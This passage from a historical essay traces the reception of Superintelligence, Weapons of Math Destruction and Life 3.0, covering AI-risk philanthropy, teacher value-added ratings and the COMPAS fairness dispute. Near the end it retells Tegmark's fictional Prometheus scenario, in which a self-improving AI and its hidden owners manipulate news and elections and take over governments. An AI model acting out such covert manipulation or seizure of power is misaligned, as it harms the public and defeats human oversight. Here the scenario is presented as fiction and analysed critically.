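| 2011–2012 | GiveWell talks with Tallinn and with MIRI's staff, and Karnofsky publishes a long critique of MIRI. | None |
| 2013 | He moves to San Francisco and meets more people who work on AI. Their colleagues seem uninterested in the risk but have no particular argument against it. | None |
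| January–June 2014 | His team begins an investigation and interviews Stuart Russell and other computer scientists. | Slight: he skims it before it comes out. |
| From July 2014 | Public figures praise the book, and he finds its critics unconvincing. | Large |
| January 2015 | Open Philanthropy attends a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico, organised by Tegmark's institute. | Indirect |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy adds its own money to the Future of Life Institute's grants. | Indirect |
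| 2016 | It makes AI risk a priority and gives $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. | Indirect |

Karnofsky called the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it the "most dramatic update" in his thinking about why experts seemed unconcerned. He thought the book's arguments were very similar to those MIRI had been making for years without much success, only clearer and more careful, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Instead, Russell publicly agreed that there was a problem. Other researchers criticised the book, but none used Karnofsky's argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

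The book was, in effect, a test of his theory. If experts had been withholding strong counterarguments, a much-discussed book by an Oxford philosopher gave them every reason to share those arguments. Since they did not, he concluded that no group of experts on the subject existed.

This was a reasonable conclusion, but some of the evidence for it was weaker than it looked. Karnofsky was impressed partly by praise from public figures, but the most prominent of them, Musk, was already in Bostrom's acknowledgements. Russell was not a new convert either, or at least was already known to Karnofsky's team, which had interviewed him in February 2014. The lack of good counterarguments is stronger evidence, because Bostrom's friends could not have arranged it.

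Karnofsky wrote his account two years later and may have made the history of his views neater than it was, but he quotes what he had written in June 2014, a month before the book was published. He guessed then that AI researchers were neglecting something useful, and he hoped to make the cause a priority if he was right. He was therefore already leaning towards AI risk, and the book's reception probably turned that inclination into a decision, perhaps a year or two earlier than he would otherwise have made it.

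The Puerto Rico conference then confirmed his new view, and it depended on much besides the book. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that the participants did not usually sit in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks. They ended by writing an open letter that asked for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", and many prominent researchers signed it. Karnofsky thought the letter's wording was too general to be an endorsement of Bostrom.

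Some years earlier, a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California had considered the same question and mostly been sceptical. Khatchadourian attributes the change to deep learning, which had produced a run of sudden successes in recognising speech and images. Russell told him that almost everyone he talked to had seen progress they did not expect. Google had bought DeepMind before *Superintelligence* came out, and DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale. The technology would have alarmed some researchers and founders in 2015 even without Bostrom's book.

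Open Philanthropy looked for causes that were important, tractable and neglected. Karnofsky had recently come to believe in AI risk, but once Musk had given his money, he worried that the success of *Superintelligence* had made the cause too fashionable to count as neglected. In 2016 he decided that it still qualified, because Musk was by then putting his time into OpenAI and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private donor of similar size who was concentrating on the problem. By September, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to the cause, most of it in the grant to Russell's centre, according to the philanthropy report *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

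The same three criteria kept the foundation's money away from most existing harms. Karnofsky acknowledged that AI might put many people out of work and worsen inequality. But he expected such harm to develop gradually, to fall well short of a global catastrophe and to attract other donors, so his foundation was less likely to concentrate on it. He also wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to current AI systems. By this reasoning, a hiring test that rejects disabled applicants would rank low however well a book described it. A donor using these criteria would have separated AI risk from AI ethics without reading either side's books. Other foundations, with other criteria, would support the ethics authors.

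In its 2015 write-up, Open Philanthropy also made clear that it did not endorse every argument in *Superintelligence*. It called the book the most detailed case for one particular risk and advised readers to read it together with the responses. For anyone who wanted something shorter, it suggested a blog.

### Headlines, a blog and a profile

The headline above Pasick's story changed Musk's "AI" to "robots". This was typical of the book's press coverage, in which the news was usually that a famous man was afraid. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, wrote for ABC News that Musk feared AI more than nuclear war, omitting his "potentially". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* noted that thousands of people had shared or liked the message. A Digital Trends story opened with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had already spoken of the dangers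 of AI, and added that Musk apparently felt the same way; the two names would appear together for years.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute tried to tone down Musk's endorsement. Its web page for the book quotes his recommendation and his advice to be careful, but stops just before his mention of nuclear weapons, which reporters had put in their headlines. Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people tended to fit any complicated new idea into a familiar cliché, and that "for some bizarre reason" they felt they had to bring up science fiction novels and films.

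The most successful retelling of *Superintelligence* came from outside the press. In January 2015 Tim Urban published two long, very informal posts on his blog, Wait But Why, that largely summarised the book for people who knew nothing about AI. *The AI Revolution*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reported on the day the second appeared that readers had shared the first 22,000 times. Its author expected Urban's posts to be the main popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years, with Bostrom's book as the longer companion. Open Philanthropy also recommended Urban's posts, although it did not agree with everything in them. *Superintelligence FAQ*, another retelling "loosely adapted" from the book, appeared after AlphaGo's victories at Go.

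Sales figures therefore understate how many people met Bostrom's argument, and they give little indication of which version those people met. Someone who read only Urban got a lively account of the paperclips and the intelligence explosion, without the warning in Bostrom's preface that much of the book is probably wrong. Karnofsky was uneasy about such publicity in general. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude or inaccurate coverage, which might lead governments to regulate too early or badly.

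Khatchadourian's profile in *The New Yorker* of 23 November 2015 was the most careful account to reach a large general audience. He traced Bostrom's ideas to the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists who met on an internet mailing list in the 1990s and hoped that technology would abolish death. Bostrom joined their discussions in 1996. The main founder of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, had also been a member of the list. Khatchadourian wrote that *Superintelligence* was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of academic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins. This agrees with Karnofsky's first impression of the book. It also helps to explain the reception, because the ideas had been available for years but had not come from an Oxford professor published by a university press.

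According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's supporters were comparing *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring* within a year and a half of its publication, long before anyone could know what it had achieved. Meyer and Rohlinger distrust this kind of founding story, and the supporters were telling it while the events were still going on.

Khatchadourian also recorded an early version of the quarrel between the two communities. He reported that many AI researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from the technology's nearer benefits and moral dilemmas. Most were busy with privacy, unemployment, weapons or driverless cars. When Khatchadourian asked him about this growing interest in practical ethics, Bostrom was dismayed. He feared it would "swallow up" the longer-term worries, though he allowed that building bridges between the communities might be useful.

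Neither O'Neil's book nor Tegmark's was out yet, so neither can have caused this rivalry. The researchers at Asilomar had also divided short-term from long-term questions, and had decided that the short-term ones deserved more attention. But Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's book had helped to polarise the atmosphere, making it hard for researchers to take a public position in the middle. For AI risk, at least, that is some evidence that a book deepened an existing division. The other side in 2015 was mostly computer scientists with other problems to solve, and people denied jobs or loans by scoring systems had no part in the argument as he described it.

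### Famous names and missing experts

The publicity also did harm, which the sociologist Vassilis Galanos has examined most directly. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) draws on the academic study of expertise and gives a chronology of public warnings about AI by eminent scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. Galanos followed their statements through the press, then looked for their influence in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. He called these people "expanding experts" because they used authority earned in one field to speak about another. He argued that they had systematically shaped the picture of AI as a threat to human existence, while people who knew the technology were largely absent from the debate. He concluded that governments should bring AI experts into policymaking.

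The headlines did favor people from outside AI research, such as Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, who made cars and rockets. Wilks (2019), in a public lecture on the dangers of AI, still introduced *Superintelligence* as a best-seller applauded by "Musk, Gates, and Hawking", and suggested that science fiction had helped to inspire it. Reporters paid much less attention to Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, who wrote in praise quoted on the book's own web page that every intelligent person should read it.

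It goes too far as a description of the debate behind the headlines. Russell was an AI expert, as were many of those who signed the Puerto Rico letter and many of the researchers who rejected Bostrom's case. There is also a deeper disagreement about what counts as expertise here. Galanos wanted AI specialists to have more say, whereas Karnofsky had decided that no existing field covered the question, because knowing how to build a program that recognises photographs does not tell anyone how a far more capable system would behave or how governments would respond to it. Karnofsky's view seems more persuasive for 2014, when such systems were purely hypothetical, than now, when laboratories test capable models for deception and record what they find.

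The claim about governments is the most interesting part of Galanos's study and the hardest to establish. A chronology showing that officials repeated a warning after celebrities had made it does not show that the officials would otherwise have written something different, especially in years when AI was advancing quickly and governments wanted policies on it. In the talk *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) went further and called the data behind Bostrom's book "suspicious" in terms of expertise. If he meant the surveys in which researchers guessed when human-level AI would arrive, the criticism may be fair, but it does little to weaken the book, because Bostrom said that his argument did not depend on the date.

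### Readers and recruits

A book can impress billionaires and reporters without bringing many people into a movement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which asked effective altruists how they had first heard of effective altruism, offers a rough test. Only about 6% of the 2,137 people who answered named a book, while 14% named a personal contact. Another 9.6% named LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and 9.6% named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

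Respondents could also say which book, and 139 did. Half of them mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, who writes about the duty to help the world's poor, and 35% mentioned William MacAskill, the author of *Doing Good Better*. The published summary does not list Bostrom among the main answers, though some of the remaining comments may have named him. One of the 115 comments about podcasts mentioned him. Five people whose route was 80,000 Hours mentioned Wait But Why, while about fourteen of those who came through LessWrong credited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky.

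These numbers rule out the idea that *Superintelligence* brought most effective altruists into the movement, which is unsurprising because the book isn't about effective altruism. They are a poor guide to the book's influence on AI safety. If somebody heard about effective altruism from a friend in 2012, read Bostrom in 2014 and then changed careers, the survey would record only the friend's influence. It would also miss an engineer who read the book and went into AI safety without ever joining the movement. Comparable figures for AI safety researchers would be a much better test, but there don't seem to be any.

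Newcomers to the field probably read *Superintelligence* whatever had brought them in, because there was little else to read. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, later argued that the classic case for AI risk had received too little scrutiny for the effort people were investing in it. He said in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that, apart from *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, very little had been written about how an AI accident could threaten humanity's survival. If he was right, the book may have shaped the beliefs of many more people than it brought into the field.

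## Weapons of Math Destruction and the public case against scoring systems, 2016

While Open Philanthropy was funding research on machines that nobody could yet build, Cathy O'Neil was writing about much simpler software in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which Crown published in September 2016. Some of it just added up points from a questionnaire, she recalled in SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026). She thinks an algorithm's complexity has little to do with how frightening it is. She worries more when a system is secret, when nobody is responsible for its mistakes and when people cannot opt out.

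### Opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" if it is opaque, operates on a large scale and does damage. These three conditions make one another worse. People can't contest a score if they can't find out how the system produced it. Scale leaves them fewer alternatives, since other employers could buy the same personality test that Kyle Behm had failed at Kroger. Evelyn Lamb adds in her review for *Scientific American* (2016) that better-off readers seldom notice these systems because they mostly harm other people.

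O'Neil's first example, in the book's introduction, comes from Washington, D.C. In 2009 Michelle Rhee, the head of the city's schools, introduced a teacher rating called IMPACT. The district dismissed the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers after the first year and another 5%, or 206 people, after the second. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, was among the 206, although one evaluation had called her "one of the best teachers I've ever come into contact with". Half of her rating came from a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The consulting firm Mathematica had designed the system. Wysocki did not understand the scores, and she thought no one else did either.

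### What one class reveals about a teacher

The calculation starts with a prediction for each pupil, which the model makes from earlier test results and from circumstances such as poverty or a learning disability. The teacher's score is the average difference between what the pupils achieved and what the model predicted:

value added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

Education Week (2014) illustrates value-added scoring with a girl who does better than 30% of her peers in ninth grade. She is expected to do at least that well in tenth, and if she does better than 50% of them, her maths teacher gets credit for the 20-point gain. The method assumes that each teacher adds some expected amount to every pupil's score, which *Value-Added Measures in Education* (2015) counts among the method's "very dubious premises".

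A pupil's result can also change for reasons unrelated to the teacher. O'Neil imagines a ten-year-old who may be moving house, worrying about a brother in trouble with the law or hiding from a bully. Averaging over a class cancels some of these effects, but slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pupils.

Suppose such accidents have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points per pupil, and the real differences between teachers have a standard deviation of 3 points. For a class of 25, the error in the average is 20 ÷ √25, or 4 points. Variation adds up in squares, so teaching accounts for 9 parts of the variation in average scores and luck for 16, which makes teaching's share only 36%. Cutting the error to 1 point would take 400 pupils. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why O'Neil called it "statistically unsound,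 even laughable" to judge anyone on 25 or 30 children.

In 2012, as New York City prepared to release individual teachers' ratings, The Nation's *NYC to Release Teachers' 'Value-Added' Ratings* reported margins of error of up to 35 points out of 100 for maths teachers and 53 for English teachers. Rubinstein (2012), in *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2*, found little correlation between teachers' 2009 and 2010 ratings. He also found hundreds of teachers whom the city had rated both highly effective and highly ineffective in the same year, often because it scored them separately for maths and reading. The second finding is weaker evidence against the ratings, since a teacher can teach maths well and reading badly.

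Tim Clifford, a New York English teacher whom O'Neil interviewed, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He thought neither number meant anything. In the book's seventh chapter, he says he has seen great teachers decide they were mediocre because of such scores and drift towards test preparation.

If the ratings were pure chance, about one teacher in 400 would jump from 6 or below to 96 or above. With the partly informative scores in the illustration, roughly one in 4,000 would. New York issued some 18,000 ratings in 2010, so a few such cases would turn up either way. Clifford's scores show how badly the system could misjudge one person, but the weak correlation across thousands of teachers is much better evidence against the system as a whole.

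Basing a teacher's score on more pupils would not make it accurate if the pupils' starting scores were false. In *Alien Algorithms*, O'Neil (2016) describes a dismissed teacher who suspected that colleagues had cheated on the previous year's tests to earn bonuses. Some of the children had scored well but struggled with basic reading. If cheating had added 30 points to the scores of five pupils in a class of 25, the model's prediction for the class average would be 6 points too high, and an honest new teacher would start the year 6 points behind.

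### The builder's reply

One of the people who built the Washington model answered O'Neil in Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*. He pointed out that value-added scores made up only half of a teacher's rating at first and 35% later, and that only about a fifth of the city's teachers received them. Classroom observations served as a check, because the district would notice if the two measures kept disagreeing. The model was not secret either, since Mathematica had put five technical reports about it online. O'Neil had not contacted him or anyone else at the firm.

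He is right about the reports, and O'Neil should have called. But a technical report that a statistician can follow doesn't let a fifth-grade teacher check her own score. The point about observations is weaker, since Wysocki lost her job even though her value-added score conflicted with what her observers had written.

In *Cathy O'Neil*, Ravitch (2016) reports that the most common response O'Neil heard on her book tour was also that the score was only one of several measures. Ravitch, a historian of education and a leading opponent of the ratings, asked why anyone would include an invalid measure at all. Another answer is that a measure's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its official weight. If the two measures count equally, and observers give nearly every teacher between 80 and 90 while value-added scores run from 1 to 100, the value-added scores will decide almost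 every case.

Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2018) raises a different objection, that O'Neil attributes too much agency to algorithms and so misses the politics behind them. Rhee and her officials chose the weights and decided how many teachers to dismiss. The Obama administration had also encouraged them by offering states more than $4 billion to adopt formal teacher assessments, as O'Neil herself wrote in Bloomberg View's *Don't Grade Teachers With a Bad Algorithm*. She seems to have come to share the review's view, or perhaps always held it, since in 2026 she described her work as auditing bureaucracies, not algorithms.

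Teachers were already challenging their ratings before the book appeared. In May 2016 a judge in New York found that the state's rating of Sheri Lederman, a Long Island teacher, was "arbitrary and capricious".

### Proxies that bring about what they predict

Test scores are a proxy for learning. Employers may likewise use credit scores as a proxy for punctuality, on the theory that people who pay their bills on time also arrive on time. O'Neil objects that this makes poverty worse. Somebody falls ill, misses payments, is turned down for a job because of a low credit score, and then misses more payments. Because the employer never hires this person, it never learns that they would have been punctual.

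O'Neil uses "feedback" to describe two faults that often occur together. A model may lack the feedback that would correct it. If Amazon started recommending books on lawn care to teenage girls, sales would fall and its engineers would fix the program, but Washington could not learn much from teachers it had already dismissed. A model's scores may also help bring about what they predict, which she calls a feedback loop.

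O'Neil's account of prison sentences combines proxies with a feedback loop. A recidivism model, which estimates the chance that an offender will commit another crime, may use the person's age at first contact with the police. Police have stopped black people more often, so a black defendant is likely to have had that contact earlier and to receive a higher score. A judge who sees the score may impose a longer sentence. The prisoner then spends more years among other criminals and returns to the same poor neighbourhood with a record, which makes it harder to find work. If he offends again, the model's prediction appears correct. Predictive policing can work in a similar way. Software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, the officers record more crimes there, and the software uses those records to send them back.

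In *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, Collins (2017) accepts much of this but finds O'Neil inconsistent about proxies. O'Neil criticises the use of personality tests in hiring, partly because they predict job performance only a third as well as cognitive tests, yet she approves of the legal limits on using IQ tests. Employers who cannot legally use IQ tests will probably use the less predictive personality tests instead.

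More accurate scores would not resolve every objection to scoring systems. O'Neil reports that Florida drivers with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. Collins explains that a credit score predicts both how likely customers are to have accidents and how they will respond to a higher price. It is unclear how much of the $1,552 reflects each prediction. An insurer could keep improving its prediction of how customers respond to price without making the price any fairer.

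### Machine Bias and two meanings of fairness

*Machine Bias*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, had introduced many readers to recidivism scores in May 2016, more than three months before O'Neil's book came out. It examined COMPAS, Northpointe's system for rating defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, none of them about race. The article opens with Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery who had shoplifted tools. COMPAS rated Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

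Because two cases prove little, the reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, rated in 2013 and 2014. They matched pretrial scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
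|---|---|---|
| No new offence, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new offence, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New offence, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New offence, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score (45% against 23%). Northpointe rejected the analysis and based its defence on the last row. A higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten of the people in each group who received one reoffended.

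Both sides had their figures right, and no programmer could have satisfied both. In these data 51% of black defendants reoffended and 39% of white ones. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its higher-risk defendants who reoffend, and *t* the share of its reoffenders whom the score catches. Then:

false alarm rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *t*

Suppose an improved system flagged 72% of the defendants who went on to reoffend, and 63% of those it flagged did reoffend, whether they were black or white. These are the actual figures for black defendants. The false alarm rate would still be 45% for black defendants and about 27% for white ones, because the two groups' reoffending rates differ. Unless the predictions are perfect, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. A judge needs a score of 8 to mean the same thing for every defendant,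 but a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false alarm rate.

Both sides' figures use arrests as a proxy for crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, *p* is too high for black defendants, and a score can closely match the arrest records and still misjudge how likely people are to reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error made little difference to the false alarm rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

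ProPublica's article prepared readers for O'Neil's book, but it can't have given her the idea, because she began planning the book around 2012. ProPublica wasn't the first to raise the subject. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, had warned in 2014 that risk scores might bring bias into the courts, and other news organisations had covered the scores in 2015. Journalists, officials and O'Neil had come to the same worry in different ways. In February 2017 O'Neil held a public conversation at New York University with Julia Angwin, one of the ProPublica reporters, and later published an audience member's letter about it on her blog (Doskow (2017), in *Guest post*).

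### Would a person judge better?

Collins also asked what O'Neil was comparing the algorithms with. O'Neil's stories are mostly about people a system wrongly rejected, and the mistakes of the managers and judges it replaced are much harder to see. The same question came up in August 2017, when Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, invited three writers to respond to O'Neil's essay *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*.

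Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that people are very bad at administering justice without help. New Jersey had replaced its bail system with risk assessment software, and its jail population fell by 20% in six months. The bail rules changed at the same time, so the software doesn't account for the whole drop, though Watney thought the reform probably wouldn't have happened without it. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute added that prejudice is hard to address when it is spread over thousands of managers' private decisions. If a company trains an algorithm on those decisions, critics at least have a single target, and engineers can measure the algorithm's bias and adjust it.

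The journalist Laura Hudson took O'Neil's side. She wrote that a biased person can still decide to take a chance on somebody, while a program can't. She wanted proof that algorithms were fairer before anyone relied on them.

ProPublica's figures can't settle this, because they don't show what Broward's judges would have done without the scores. A Wisconsin judge did give an estimate for one defendant, Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers on both sides had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw a high COMPAS score for violence and gave Zilly two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's founder testified that he had not designed the system for sentencing, and the judge reduced the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. By that estimate, the score had added about six months to the sentence, and the judge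 would have exceeded the agreed year by six months even without it.

O'Neil's best answer to the comparison with people is scale. If ten employers each wrongly turn down half of all good applicants, independently of one another, only about one good applicant in a thousand will be rejected by all ten. If all ten instead buy a test that wrongly turns down only a fifth, the test is better than any of the employers, but one good applicant in five can't get a job from any of them. Collins makes the same point about lenders. The argument depends on employers making different mistakes, and where most of them share a prejudice, the old system also locks people out.

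She did not want to go back to unaided judgement everywhere. She told the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk that the right response to a flawed algorithm was often to improve it. Collins had heard the interview and was sorry not to find more of this in the book. She was more sceptical of models that score teachers. In the comments under *Why Chetty's Value-Added Model studies leave me unconvinced* (O'Neil, 2014), she wondered why "I know one when I see one" made less sense than an obscure mathematical model. The two positions are compatible, because a court may have enough data to improve a prediction, while one class of 25 pupils will never provide much information about its teacher.

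### What O'Neil would do about it

Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, praised the book's explanation of the problem in *The New York Times Book Review* but thought its section on solutions was weaker. O'Neil's proposals included a Hippocratic oath for data scientists. An oath probably would not have helped Wysocki, since the people who rated her believed they were helping children.

The Cato essay is more practical. In it, O'Neil argues that the public should settle the moral questions before engineers write any code. Her example is software that helps choose which reports of child abuse to investigate. Somebody has to decide how many innocent families may come under suspicion for each abused child the system would otherwise miss, and she doesn't think it should be the programmer. The operator should then track the errors and which groups they affect. Because fairness costs money,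 she doesn't expect any company to go first, and she wants laws that bind all of them.

Watney replied that every harm in her essay came from a public body, so the strictest rules should apply to governments. That is true of the essay, but the book also covers insurers, payday lenders and Kroger's personality test. Sanchez expected competition to correct most business mistakes, though an employer that rejects good workers without meeting them gets little evidence of its mistake. He also feared that if a regulator had to approve each change, companies would find it cheaper to deny a problem than to fix it, and he preferred to let outside researchers inspect the models. Watney wanted any algorithm that courts use against people to be open source, and all three critics of secrecy could have agreed on at least that for COMPAS.

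### An insider and her readers

O'Neil's career made her hard to dismiss as someone who disliked mathematics. She had a doctorate from Harvard, had taught at Barnard College and had joined the hedge fund D.E. Shaw shortly before the financial crisis. Afterwards she worked for a firm that measured risk and concluded that the banks, which expected to be rescued, didn't care about it. She joined Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the power of finance, and helped run a working group that met at Columbia University. In the 2026 interview she says her colleagues there taught her to think about power and about who usually suffers from bias. By then she was a data scientist in online advertising, and she began to see the same problems there. When she raised them, other data scientists told her to be quiet, as people in finance had.

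O'Neil's literary agent asked why she should be the person to criticise data science, so she co-wrote a textbook, *Doing Data Science* (2013), partly as a "calling card". Unlike Musk and Hawking, who used their fame from other fields to publicise AI risk, O'Neil was criticising her own field. She knew the statistics of teacher ratings better than she knew schools, which may be why Mathematica's reply did most damage on points that she could have settled with a telephone call. She had also recently started a company that audits algorithms, so she stood to gain if the book persuaded people that algorithms needed auditing.

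The general press was enthusiastic. According to the Social Science Research Council's entry for the book, it made the *New York Times* best-seller list, the paper's list of 100 notable books of the year and the National Book Award longlist. O'Neil announced Shirky's review in capital letters in *New York Times Book Review and more!* (O'Neil, 2016). The book's page on the website of Penguin Random House, Crown's parent company, quotes the *Financial Times* calling it "a manual for the twenty-first century citizen". Publishers select favorable quotations, and the page omits Shirky's doubts about O'Neil's solutions.

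Specialists' reviews are a better guide to who might use the book. The technology-law reviewer at Jotwell, who did not work on education, was struck by the stories of dismissed teachers. The reviewer found the book "in parts intemperate" but thought the times called for that. Raher reviewed it in *Automated Justice* (2017) for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass imprisonment. Ravitch recommended it to opponents of teacher ratings before she had read it. INFORMS's *Disarming 'Weapons of Math Destruction'* (2017) presented its warnings to professional analysts, the people who build such models. O'Neil also had a regular column at Bloomberg View, whose readers included many people in finance. In 2019 the Mathematical Association of America gave the book its Euler Book Prize, which honours books likely to improve the public's view of mathematics.

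Many of these readers already had a cause. Ravitch already thought teacher ratings were unfair, but she could now point to a Harvard mathematician who agreed. The book also gave campaigners against teacher ratings and those against prison scores a common name for what they opposed. It is less clear that it turned people without a cause into activists.

*Weapons of Math Destruction* also found readers among people who worried about AI risk. *Book Review*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, called it "an easy read, but a frustrating one". The reviewer had been excited to read it because the distortions caused by rewarding whatever can be measured seemed to be among the biggest issues of the age, but found only some discussion of them in the book. Bostrom's paperclip factory and Washington's teacher ratings both had this flaw.

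O'Neil met enthusiasts for advanced technology when she spoke at the 2017 TED conference, where Musk also spoke. The truckers and teachers she had interviewed for the book had described algorithms as something happening to them, but people in the TED audience told her that the technology was happening for them, and some were looking forward to connecting their brains to the internet. She remembers thinking, "This is the new divide." That October she published an essay on futurists in *Boston Review*.

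## Life 3.0 and the dispute over which dangers count, 2017

O'Neil's essay came out two months after Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. She complained that most futurists talked about science fiction while algorithms were already sorting people into winners and losers. Tegmark's book has a long chapter on courts, weapons and jobs, so it could have served as a counterexample, but neither O'Neil nor Scott Alexander, the blogger who answered her, mentioned it. They argued about who the futurists were and what had happened at a conference in California.

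### Life that can rebuild itself

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) defines life as any process that can keep its complexity and copy itself, which could include machines. He sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. In his terms, a creature's hardware is its body, and its software is the knowledge and rules it uses to decide what to do.

Tegmark classes bacteria as Life 1.0. Many of them find sugar by changing direction whenever there is less of it than a couple of seconds ago. This rule is in their DNA, and only evolution can alter it. People are Life 2.0 because they rewrite much of their software by learning. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes of information and their DNA about one gigabyte, so an adult must have learned nearly everything they know after birth. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could also redesign its hardware. The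 boundaries are blurred, and Tegmark allows that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

Robin Hanson, the economist who had doubted Bostrom's fast transition, thought this scheme misdescribed the book. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he objected that Tegmark says little about redesigning hardware and writes mainly about a future "singularity", a sudden runaway improvement in AI. He seems right about the emphasis, but the scheme still affects how the book reads. It presents AI as an event in the history of the universe, and on that scale a wrongly rejected job application is easy to overlook.

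The book opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company that has built an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems but vastly faster. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall its tenth version can earn money by doing small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is making about a million dollars a day.

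The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and sell only products that they think cannot help it escape, such as animated films. After three months the films bring in more than $100 million a day. Prometheus then designs new technology, which the team sells through companies whose ownership it hides. The team also starts free news channels, which win people's trust and then change their opinions. Parties with the Omegas' slogans, among them democracy, tax cuts and open borders, win elections and weaken their own governments. An alliance of Omega companies takes over the governments' work, and a single hidden group ends up running the planet. Most people are better off. The poorest half of the world's population had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so winning their gratitude costs little.

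In this version, Prometheus never escapes. It does what its owners want, unlike the machine in Bostrom's paperclip factory, and nobody else knows who those owners are. Tegmark later asks readers to suppose the company's chief executive had the aims of Hitler or Stalin, and describes a police state in which everyone wears a bracelet that records conversations and can inject a lethal poison. Tegmark starts with the question of who would own the AI, which Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl leaves out. His concern is close to O'Neil's complaint about secret systems.

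Tegmark leaves the Omegas' final plan open and devotes a later chapter to twelve possible futures. People and machines might coexist, either with private property or with wealth shared equally. A superintelligence might rule as a benevolent dictator, protect people discreetly like a god, or only prevent anyone from building another. People might keep one imprisoned and live off its inventions. Machines might conquer humanity, succeed it as its children, or keep a few people as a zoo keeps animals. The remaining three futures are a permanent surveillance state, a return to pre-industrial life, and self-destruction.

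Tegmark asks readers which future they want and invites them to answer on his institute's website. He calls this "the most important conversation of our time" and thinks it should not be limited to AI researchers. He was addressing a much wider audience than Bostrom, who had written for a few investigators. But *Publishers Weekly* noted that Tegmark also admits controlling a superintelligence may be almost impossible, in which case readers' preferences may not count for much.

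### Judges, weapons and jobs

The chapter on the near future includes a passage on "robojudges", programs that would decide court cases. To show how human courts fail, Tegmark cites the case of Byron De La Beckwith, who murdered the civil rights leader Medgar Evers. Two all-white Mississippi juries failed to convict him in 1964, but another jury did so thirty years later on essentially the same physical evidence. Tegmark also cites a controversial study of Israeli judges, who denied about 35% of parole requests just after breakfast and over 85% just before lunch. A robojudge would not get hungry, could read all the latest forensic research and would cost much less. Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017) highlights this passage and credits him with recognizing that the issue is not so simple.

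Tegmark does raise serious doubts about robojudges. They might have bugs or be hacked. Neural networks often beat older programs but are much harder to understand, and he thinks a convicted person deserves a better explanation than that the system learned from a lot of data. He asks whether a program that linked reoffending to race would be a racist robojudge in need of reprogramming. He then gives one sentence to a 2016 study of bias in American risk scores, evidently ProPublica's.

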